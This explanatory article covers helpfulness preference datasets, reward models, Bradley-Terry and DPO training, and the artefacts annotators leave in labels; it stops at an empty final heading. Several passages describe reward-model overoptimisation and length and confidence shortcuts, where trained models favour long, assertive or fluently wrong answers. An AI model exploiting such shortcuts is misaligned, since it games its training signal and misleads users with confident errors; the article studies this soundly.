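# Helpfulness preference datasets that leave helpfulness undefined, and the shortcuts reward models learn from them

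## How preference labels become a reward, and what they leave out

A helpfulness preference dataset contains prompts, each with two responses and a label recording which one somebody preferred. Companies and researchers use these datasets to turn a language model, which continues text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a model to the recorded preferences, then train the assistant to write responses that this model scores highly. Many of the datasets are public, and many include no explanation of what made the preferred response more helpful.

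Developers turned to preferences because helpfulness is hard to specify in advance. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two assistants' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can prefer one, but neither is the correct answer. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now also train on the result of that check. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training an assistant. It deals largely with style and with preferences that are hard to measure.

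### One question, two responses, one label

A user asks a language model why winter is colder than summer, and the model writes two responses. Response A opens with a line in bold that correctly gives the tilt of the Earth's axis as the cause of the seasons. Three bullet points add that the axis leans by about 23 degrees, that the hemisphere leaning towards the Sun gets longer days and more direct light, and that the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. Response B is a single sentence that wrongly attributes the cold to the Earth being further from the Sun in winter. An annotator reads both and clicks on A.

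A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which one the annotator preferred. To collect such pairs, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two responses at every turn. The workers could also mark how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so training did not distinguish a strong preference from a milder one.

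The annotator can be a person or a language model. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) notes that the open datasets UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 take their judgements from GPT-4-class models, while HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use human raters.

### From labels to a score

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give each response a single score. Developers usually start from a language model and attach a small layer that outputs one number where the original would output words. They then need an assumption that connects scores with choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

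P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it a 95% chance.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. For a pair that A won, the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

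loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

If the reward model scores A, the preferred response, one point higher than the other response, the loss is 0.31. If it scores A one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training raises A's score relative to the other. The loss is averaged over every pair in the dataset. This method is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and fitted to human preferences with this objective.

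The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to the score of every response to the seasons question would leave all the predicted probabilities unchanged. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself and can't be read as "4.2 units of helpfulness". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says more generally that the score represents whatever aspects of the response the annotator was using, on the kind of examples in the dataset.

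### From a score to an assistant

The simplest way to use a reward model is without changing the policy, the language model that writes the responses. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Bai and colleagues collected part of their data this way, most often with N = 16.

RLHF changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Repeated over many thousands of prompts, this maximises

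average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y a response that the policy π writes, and π₀ the model that the policy started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The whole second term is the KL penalty. With a large β the policy barely changes; with β at zero only the score counts.

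The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate, at best, on responses like those in its training pairs, and a policy trained to raise its score can produce very different ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised harder against a small model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

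Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: for any reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

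r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But it is the same number for A and for B, and the Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(A) / π₀(A)] − β log [π(B) / π₀(B)])

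One training step on the seasons pair makes A more likely and B less likely. The change is larger when the policy's implied ranking puts B above A. DPO saves developers from training a separate reward model and takes much less computing, but it still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and the preference labels, so it can't recover information the labels leave out.

### What the click does not record

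The annotator preferred A. Many reasons would have produced the same click:

- A gives the right cause, and B repeats a common mistake.
- A is longer.
- A has a bold opening line and bullet points.
- A contains more facts, including a figure in degrees, whether or not they are the facts that matter.
- A sounds like an expert, and the annotator, who has forgotten the astronomy, went by the sound.

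Reward models that score responses on different grounds can fit the same preference label equally well. Suppose a labeler prefers A, a correct response of 75 words, to B, an incorrect response of 15 words. One reward model gives one point for a correct answer and zero for an incorrect one. Another ignores the content and gives one point for every 60 words. Both score A one point higher than B, so both predict with 73% probability that A will be preferred, and both incur a loss of 0.31. Yet they would produce very different assistants. In best-of-N selection, for example, the word-counting model would select the longest of the N responses, whether or not it was correct.

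More pairs can separate the two models if they include cases such as a short correct answer preferred to a long incorrect one, which the word-counting model fits badly. If the dataset has few such cases, the two models fit the labels about equally well.

A dataset artefact is a regularity in the data that predicts the label but is not what makes a response helpful. The term comes from work on a different task, natural language inference. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used it for patterns that the framing of an annotation task leaves in the data. They stressed that artefacts do not make any single example incorrect. In the seasons pair, for instance, A deserved to win and the label is right. The problem appears across the whole dataset, when winners are longer more often than their helpfulness accounts for. *Data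 Checklist* (2024) examined two open datasets, SHP and the helpfulness part of Bai and colleagues' data, and found that in both, length alone carried some information about which response won, though much less than the full text did.

A shortcut is a model's reliance on an artefact in its training data in place of helpfulness. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the general phenomenon with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance on pictures that broke it, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the network had no way to learn from them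 which one the researchers intended.

An example from Bai and colleagues' own reward models shows how hard it is to diagnose a shortcut in real text. A user asks how American presidential elections work. One response admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other is a fluent, several-paragraph account that cites a government website but says there are 270 electors and that 250 are needed to win. (The true figures are 538 and 270.) The reward models strongly preferred the fluent account. Its length could explain this, as could its polish, its authoritative tone, or a reasonable penalty for responses that don't attempt an answer. The researchers add that people wrote both responses, whereas the reward models were trained only on text from language models, so the example may have been unlike their training data. It shows that a reward model can strongly favour a misleading answer,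 but not which shortcut, if any, was responsible.

Whether length is an artefact depends on what counts as helpful, which many datasets leave open. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023), a study of length in RLHF, acknowledges that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise, since a longer response may be more informative. Someone who wants to understand the seasons gets more from A partly because it is longer, but someone who wants a one-line answer for a quiz does not.

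### The HelpSteer complaint

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, criticized the open datasets of the time for leaving the criteria for helpfulness opaque. They argued that researchers had defined the aspects of safety thoroughly, but for helpfulness had settled for matching whatever users or annotators happened to prefer. They called this black-box approach intellectually unsatisfying and said it wasted data and computing.

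The HelpSteer paper says that existing open datasets "do not specify what makes some responses more helpful and others less so", which anyone can check against a dataset's fields and annotator instructions. The paper's own evidence supports only a narrower claim, that some widely used datasets specified nothing and others specified attributes of doubtful relevance or rated them by doubtful means. Its overview lists no attributes for Bai and colleagues' dataset, then a popular choice with some 338,000 conversations, but lists ratings of quality, creativity and humour for Open Assistant. The paper objects that creativity and humour are the wrong attributes for most tasks, since they help in a story but can do harm in a business letter. It also treats as unreliable the ratings that GPT-4 gave in other datasets for qualities such as truthfulness.

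Wang and colleagues claim that training on datasets that leave helpfulness undefined can teach a model artefacts, such as preferring longer but unhelpful responses merely because of their length. Their example excludes cases where a longer response is better because it contains more information. The claim is causal, so reading the labelling instructions can't settle it. Testing it requires experiments on trained reward models and policies, and a way to show that the fault came from the labels rather than the training method or the underlying model. Wang and colleagues cited earlier work in support, including a study by Singhal and colleagues that found a strong correlation between reward scores and length. The remedy Wang and colleagues proposed was a dataset with attribute ratings, which score qualities such as correctness and verbosity separately.

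Defining helpfulness for annotators may not reduce the artefacts in preference data, because artefacts can appear even when the criteria are clear. In the data that Gururangan and colleagues studied, crowdworkers were given a sentence and asked to write one statement that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. A simple classifier that saw only the workers' statements, never the original sentence, still identified the correct category for 67% of them in one dataset, where always guessing the most common category would have scored 34%. Negations, for instance, were a sign that a statement was false, and some of the telltale words even appeared in the example in the workers' guidelines. Preference annotators mostly choose between texts that a model has written, so these writing habits cannot enter preference data in the same way. It is also possible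 to avoid an artefact without defining helpfulness. If annotators without any instructions all rewarded accuracy, and long and short responses were right equally often, length would not help a reward model predict their choices.

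## What open datasets told their annotators about helpfulness

Annotators can work from detailed criteria that the published data leaves out, so checking the HelpSteer paper's claim that open datasets leave helpfulness undefined requires reading the annotation instructions as well as the data.

### Anthropic's HH-RLHF

Anthropic released HH-RLHF in April 2022. HH stands for helpful and harmless, and Bai and colleagues collected the two kinds of preference separately. In the helpful part, workers asked a language model for help with anything that could be done through text alone, such as answering a question or editing a document. At each turn they chose the "more helpful and honest" of two responses, making about four choices in a typical conversation. In the harmless part, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response.

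Bai and colleagues wanted to test training techniques and did not aim to prescribe what "helpful" means. For the most part, they write, "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Implicit criteria are the standards that annotators apply when the instructions state none.

The workers had more guidance than that sentence suggests. The researchers told them outright that "lying isn't helpful". A pop-up with the basic instructions linked to a longer page, where the researchers asked workers to consider whether a response was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help, like one a friend or an expert might make. They explained that someone in a difficult personal situation might need empathy, but someone with a practical question would want a concise answer. They also warned against made-up facts, statistics and websites, and against responses in which the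 model posed as a person.

Worked examples showed how to apply this advice. A user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. To quote $317 for 8 October is terrible, because the model has no access to prices. To admit that it can't search the internet is good. It is better still to admit this, recommend a search engine and offer a rough estimate of a few hundred dollars. (The model answer bases its estimate on a distance of roughly two thousand miles. The real distance is closer to 700, which shows how easily an error slips past a reader in an otherwise sensible response.)

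These are informal criteria. A worker applying them would prefer A to B in the seasons pair, provided they knew the astronomy or looked it up. The researchers were inconsistent about checking facts. They asked workers on the longer page to check specific claims, but Bai and colleagues write that they did not expect much fact-checking. The published excerpts contain no rule for weighing a small error against a missing detail, or for deciding whether bullet points improve an answer. The researchers evidently thought that the right length depended on the request, because in a later message they suggested that selected workers sometimes ask for a very concise response and sometimes for a long one, and reward the model for complying.

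The researchers began with US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and found that about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data. They read samples of those workers' conversations, kept working with the people who wrote the most varied and sophisticated ones, and added freelancers from the platform Upwork after similar checks. They conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge responses well, and writing was easier to check. They did not screen anyone on their choices between responses, and measured agreement on those labels only afterwards.

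### The case for leaving helpfulness open

Bai and colleagues argue that human feedback is most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. Most people can tell which of two replies to an anxious message is more comforting, though few could write a rule for it. A written rule would also have had to cover requests nobody had foreseen. In HH-RLHF, the person choosing between replies had also written the request, so they knew more about what would help than they could have learned from any guideline.

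The researchers also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make their dataset about as valuable for the effort as a smaller one with more checking. Pooling many people's choices removes some individual quirks. If one worker likes bullet points and another dislikes them, their choices pull a reward model in opposite directions and roughly cancel, while their shared preference for correct answers remains. But pooling also preserves any preference most workers share, including any bias toward long or confident answers, and adding workers makes such a pattern easier to learn. The crowd was also small, at 20 people, and the researchers discussed difficult cases with their selected workers in a shared Slack channel, which may have made the workers' choices less independent.

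*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) separates descriptive annotation, which records what each annotator believes, from prescriptive annotation, which has every annotator apply one belief set out in guidelines. Descriptive labels suit surveys of opinion, while prescriptive labels suit training a model that should apply one view consistently. The paper advises dataset builders to choose one and document it. HH-RLHF mixes the two, because its workers followed their own intuitions and its researchers then trained a reward model as if every label reflected a single standard.

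These arguments favour asking annotators for a choice rather than a formula, but they are not reasons against asking afterwards what decided that choice.

### Detailed criteria, a single verdict

OpenAI gave its annotators far more to work with for *WebGPT* (2021), a language model that answered questions by searching the web and citing what it found. The company engaged 56 contractors, most of them with a degree, and gave them a video and a detailed instruction document. In the full procedure, a contractor rated how trustworthy each answer's references were, marked each claim for relevance and for how well the evidence supported it, and compared the two answers on several qualities. Only then came a final rating for overall usefulness. OpenAI suggested criteria for that rating, in descending order of priority:

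1. whether the answer contains unsupported information
2. whether it answers the core question
3. whether it adds other helpful information
4. how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors
5. how much of it is irrelevant

This comes close to a definition of helpfulness, but the reward model learned only from the final rating. The researchers also merged "much better" with "better". For most of the project, contractors had to give only the final rating on nine out of ten comparisons.

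The researchers also trained the reward model to predict some of the other ratings as well as the final one, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. This is weaker evidence against detailed criteria than it looks, because accuracy was measured by predicting the contractors' final ratings on held-out pairs. A reward model that relies on a shortcut can do well on that measure if the held-out pairs contain the same artefact.

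*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAssistant, an open-source project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote the prompts and nearly all the responses, in 35 languages, and ranked one another's work. The guidelines told them to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, to penalise replies that bury the requested information in superfluous detail, and not to rank by length. They were to rank a reply that admits to not knowing the answer below a correct reply but above an incorrect one. That rule covers a case Anthropic's reward models got wrong, when they scored a fluent but false account of presidential elections above an admission of ignorance.

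To encourage longer messages, the designers also put a progress bar under the text box where volunteers wrote replies, which worked against the rule on length. If the more conscientious volunteers responded to it, longer replies would tend to be better, and length would predict the rankings even though nobody ranked by length. The guidelines also told volunteers to penalise replies that were hard to read for lack of formatting, so at least some of the preference for formatting in this dataset is deliberate.

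Volunteers separately rated messages for traits such as quality, creativity and humour, the attributes that the HelpSteer paper's overview lists. But quality was defined as adherence to the guidelines, and the rankings had their own rules.

For UltraFeedback, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. They gathered about 64,000 prompts and collected responses to each from four models, drawn from a pool of 17. The pool included models of different sizes from the same family, so that one writing style would appear in both good and bad responses. GPT-4 then scored the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To avoid "variable and subjective standards", the researchers described what each score meant for each of these criteria and required GPT-4 to write a rationale.

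GPT-4 could still apply criteria that were not in its written instructions. In one example from Cui and colleagues, a user asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. The scoring guide for instruction-following covers the goal of the task and any restrictions, such as a required format. GPT-4 gave 3 points to a two-sentence reply, in part because it lacked detail, and 5 points to a reply with a greeting, a four-item list and two closing paragraphs of caution. The user had not asked for detail. Cui and colleagues consider the criticism accurate, and perhaps most users would agree, but the criterion came from GPT-4 and not from the scoring guide.

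The separate scores may have improved the resulting reward model slightly. A reward model trained on several human datasets and the average of the four scores predicted the preferred answer in 65.2% of the WebGPT comparisons, compared with 62.0% when a single overall score from GPT-4 replaced the average. The gap was one point or less on three other sets of human preferences. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate scores, because GPT-4 gave each overall score without seeing the alternative responses.

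### Votes that answer no stated question

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) takes its labels from Reddit votes. Its compilers paired comments under the same post and treated the higher-scoring one as preferred, but only if it was also newer, since older comments have had longer to collect votes. The voters received no instructions from the compilers and did not know they were annotating anything. They could upvote a comment because it was useful, but also because it was funny or because they already agreed with it.

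Visitors to Chatbot Arena know that they are comparing language models, but the site gives them no criteria for choosing between responses. LMSYS, a research organisation, launched the public website in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, receives responses from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that, with so many users, it was difficult to set a grading rubric that everyone would apply consistently. The site uses pairwise comparison because visitors then only have to pick the better response, not give it an absolute score. It later became a separate project called LMArena and had collected over 3 million votes by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

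Later evidence supports part of that reasoning. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied about 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The rise also appeared among votes from the same internet address, so newcomers alone can't explain it. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Voters' unstated standard for an acceptable response had become stricter, but their choices between two responses stayed much the same.

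Preference pairs record only which response voters chose, so the stability of the stronger model's share suggests that labels collected in different months are consistent. It does not show why voters chose as they did. The share could have been just as stable if voters had consistently favoured longer responses.

### Asking for personal preferences on purpose

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and encouraged them to talk to language models about their values and controversial subjects. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers worked "without guidelines that characterise 'good' responses" because they expected disagreement among participants and wanted to record it.

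After each conversation, PRISM asked participants to rate how much qualities such as factuality, fluency, creativity and helpfulness had mattered to their choice of model, and to comment in their own words. It did not define helpfulness. It did instruct the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so that length, a likely artefact, would not confound the preferences.

In a survey before the conversations, most participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness are important, with averages between 86 and 89 on a scale of 0 to 100. They disagreed widely on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54. A common definition might therefore work for accuracy, where guidelines would overrule few of these people, but guidelines on values would overrule many.

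*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, Italy, France, Brazil and India. The researchers told annotators to choose among four responses based on their personal preferences. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. One annotator praised a response for its "measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace.

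The same project showed that preference labels can't reflect an annotator's criteria, stated or not, unless the responses differ on them. Responses sampled from a language model in the ordinary way resemble one another, so an annotator who cares about tradition, for example, may have no traditional response to choose. The researchers had a language model label pairs according to one value at a time, then trained policies on the labels. With ordinary responses, the trained policies expressed that value more strongly than the original model only about half the time, close to chance. With responses written to differ in their values, the figure rose to between 70% and 90%.

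### How far the complaint holds

| Dataset | Who judged | What they judged | Criteria they received | Reasons recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpful part) | Paid crowdworkers and freelancers | Which of two responses is more helpful and honest | Informal advice and examples | None |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Order of several replies | Written ranking rules | Separate ratings of quality, creativity, humour and other traits |
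| SHP | Reddit users | Whether to vote for a comment | None | None |
| WebGPT comparisons | 56 contractors | Which of two answers is more useful overall | Five criteria in order of priority | Detailed ratings, often optional and unused in the final training |
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | Which of two responses is better | None | None |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Four aspects of each response | Written standard for every score | Rationale for each score |
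| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants | How good each response is | None, deliberately | Attribute ratings and comments per conversation |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators | Favourite of four responses | Personal preference | Written explanation for 44% of comparisons |

The complaint that datasets leave helpfulness undefined fits SHP and Chatbot Arena completely. It fits HH-RLHF's published data, which consist of chosen and rejected conversations, better than it fits the instructions its annotators received. It was already too broad for open datasets in general by 2023, because the WebGPT contractors, the OpenAssistant volunteers and GPT-4 had all received written criteria.

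Those criteria often don't define helpfulness, however. OpenAssistant's guidelines put "factual accuracy and helpfulness" first without explaining what helpfulness means. Cui and colleagues also left the word undefined when they instructed some of the models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses to produce content that is "positive, interesting, engaging, educational, and helpful". Only the WebGPT criteria had an explicit order of priority.

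"Helpful" also means different things in different datasets. In HH-RLHF it refers to the overall quality of a response, including its honesty. In UltraFeedback it is one of four aspects, separate from honesty and truthfulness, and PRISM's participants rated it alongside factuality and fluency. Developers nevertheless combine such datasets. Cui and colleagues trained their main reward model on UltraFeedback, SHP, the helpful part of HH-RLHF and a set of human preferences between summaries. The Bradley–Terry loss treats all these labels alike, although the annotators answered different questions.

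*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators do not normally keep track of which guideline they relied on for each example, so even good instructions usually can't be matched to individual labels. A worker who rejected a response for inventing a website and one who rejected it for rambling leave identical records. In HH-RLHF, researchers also can't compare workers, because the released data do not identify who made each choice.

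Published overviews also disagree on the number of workers. Chiang and colleagues give 143, while *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives 115. Anthropic's demographic survey covered 115 general workers and 28 selected ones, 143 in total. The lower figure apparently leaves out the selected workers, to whom Anthropic regularly sent its high-priority tasks.

### Which datasets are still in use

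HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback are still standard datasets. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of training methods, lists both among the best-known preference datasets, and *LSC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, trains on both. It uses a "binarized" version of UltraFeedback, which keeps only two of the four responses to each prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The DPO loss does not use UltraFeedback's separate scores for truthfulness, honesty and its other criteria, so the model is trained only on the preference pairs.

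HH-RLHF's popularity keeps it in use. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) trained 54 reward models on it, partly because it is widely used and partly because it separates helpfulness from harmlessness. Researchers also still use datasets of personal preferences and votes. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM to adapt models to individual users, and Chen and colleagues' study of Arena votes appeared in November 2026.

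Some recent work uses HH-RLHF's prompts without training on its preference labels. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) pairs the prompts with new demonstrations from GPT-5.1. For *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented recipe for training an assistant, the developers considered Arena, HelpSteer3 and HH-RLHF as sources of prompts and trained the final stage on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF. They used Anthropic's preference labels only to analyse the dataset. An existing open reward model scored the policy's responses, and the developers added a penalty for length. The 2022 workers' idea of helpfulness does not directly shape this training, but the policy still learns the standards that the reward model learned from its own training data.

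## What annotators reward when the criteria are their own

Only one worker judged each pair in HH-RLHF, so the published labels can't show whether a second person would have chosen the same response. To check how often people agreed, Bai and colleagues labelled about 320 pairs themselves. They matched the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and considered this poor compared with similar projects. If every pair had one correct label, and researchers and workers found it equally often and independently, 63% agreement would mean that each side was right on about three pairs in four. The reward models also did several points worse on this sample than on the full test set, so it may have been harder than most.

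Anthropic had told the workers that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. They would have chosen differently if they had tried the addresses, but probably not if Anthropic had defined helpfulness more fully.

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people relabel 1,000 of the helpfulness pairs, with three people per pair and instructions adapted from Anthropic's. The new labels matched the old ones 59% of the time. The three annotators for each pair agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

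The screen showed blurred text that became legible only under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could record what each person read. Many annotators made up their minds before the end. The words they skipped clustered in the later parts of responses, and they skipped more of the response they rejected (22 words on average) than of the one they chose (16). Someone who stops halfway will miss a mistake in the last paragraph. But skimming was not associated with more disagreement. The blurred screen also slowed people down, which may have encouraged them to skip.

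One prompt in the study asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other mentioned mayonnaise and mustard, then said that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. An annotator lingered on that claim and chose the second response. The choice may have been a mistake, or the annotator may have enjoyed the oddity.

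Agreement is not much higher elsewhere. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared one annotator's choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time.

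### What an overall score leaves out

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, investigated what an unexplained score measures. One group of crowdworkers rated responses from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked the same responses for ten types of error:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claims or offers beyond what a chatbot can do
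- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- failure to follow formatting or length requirements
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency with information in the request
- self-contradiction

The 900 responses were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were the reference answers that came with the datasets. The researchers fitted a regression that predicted the first group's scores from the errors the second group had marked. Six of the ten error types lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less. The four types with no effect were also the rarest, so the experiment can't show whether people would mind them.

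The low weight on factual errors could mean that people don't care about them or that they don't notice them. PRISM's participants had said that factuality matters a great deal to them, which favours the second explanation.

The experiment also showed that people find it hard to judge one quality at a time. As an attention check, the researchers included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, which don't depend on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form an early impression of a response and let it influence their other ratings. If so, a dataset's separate attribute ratings can still all reflect one overall impression.

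### Confident answers and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the responses by adding a hidden instruction for the model to sound cautious and uncertain, authoritative and persuasive, simple enough for a child, or complex and technical. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, this time in 1,500 responses. The researchers checked 300 of these for each error type to estimate the true rates.

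| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors in three times as many cautious responses as authoritative ones, but the researchers found errors in about twice as many authoritative responses as cautious ones. The complexity of a response had no comparable effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers marked.

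These crowdworkers were given a definition of a factual error, rather than left to use their own criteria, and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They still marked far fewer errors than the researchers did. Annotators who have a defined criterion may still lack the time, knowledge or motivation to apply it.

The researchers' own rates are rough. If the 300 responses were spread evenly over the five versions, each version had about 60, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about seven responses. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and more of them were refusals (24%, up from 3.5%), though excluding refusals did not much change the conclusions. None of this easily explains a gap as large as the one between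 2.2% and 24.6%.

Responses that sounded more confident also received higher overall scores. Assertiveness, as rated by a third group of workers, had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, and complexity had a correlation of 0.53. Better responses may just sound more assertive. But the cautious responses received the lowest scores, even though the researchers found the fewest factual errors in them. Those responses were also less informative, which could explain part of their low scores.

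Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same quality score. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, while Cohere had fine-tuned its model on preference scores without RLHF. The researchers call this finding preliminary because the two models differ in other ways too.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators can disagree because one made a mistake, because they had no rule for the case, or because they want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to separate these causes using two datasets with several annotators per pair. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response for helpfulness, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2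 pairs.

The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and assigned causes, often more than one to a pair:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Disputes over refusals made up most of the rest, mainly in MultiPref.

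The request "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database) is ambiguous. One response introduced itself as a server and described its virtues, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Both readings are reasonable, and a guideline on ambiguous requests could tell annotators how to choose. Another user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Some people want the longer answer and others don't, so a guideline could settle this case only by favoring one group.

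Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not annotator error, but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately with one another about those causes. They excluded pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, where inattention would most easily change a choice. The percentages also cover only pairs that divided annotators. Pairs that annotators agreed on may differ in length just as often, and if so, a difference in length would not explain much of the disagreement.

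The expert comparisons of research reports are separate evidence that taste plays a part. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.48 on science and technology, but 0.37 on daily life and 0.35 on the arts. The experts were far from unanimous even on law. If carelessness alone caused the disagreement, it should vary less by subject.

The form of the question can also change what people reward. Bansal and colleagues asked annotators to rate responses one at a time from 1 to 7 and, separately, to choose between the same responses in pairs. They told annotators to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgement. The two methods gave different results in 59% of 500 comparisons. In most of these, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The preferred response switched in about 14% of comparisons. In one case, annotators choosing between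 two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but annotators rating them singly penalised the denser one for its density. Some of the conflict may be ordinary disagreement between annotators, since the researchers collected the two kinds of judgement independently.

### Would a definition raise agreement?

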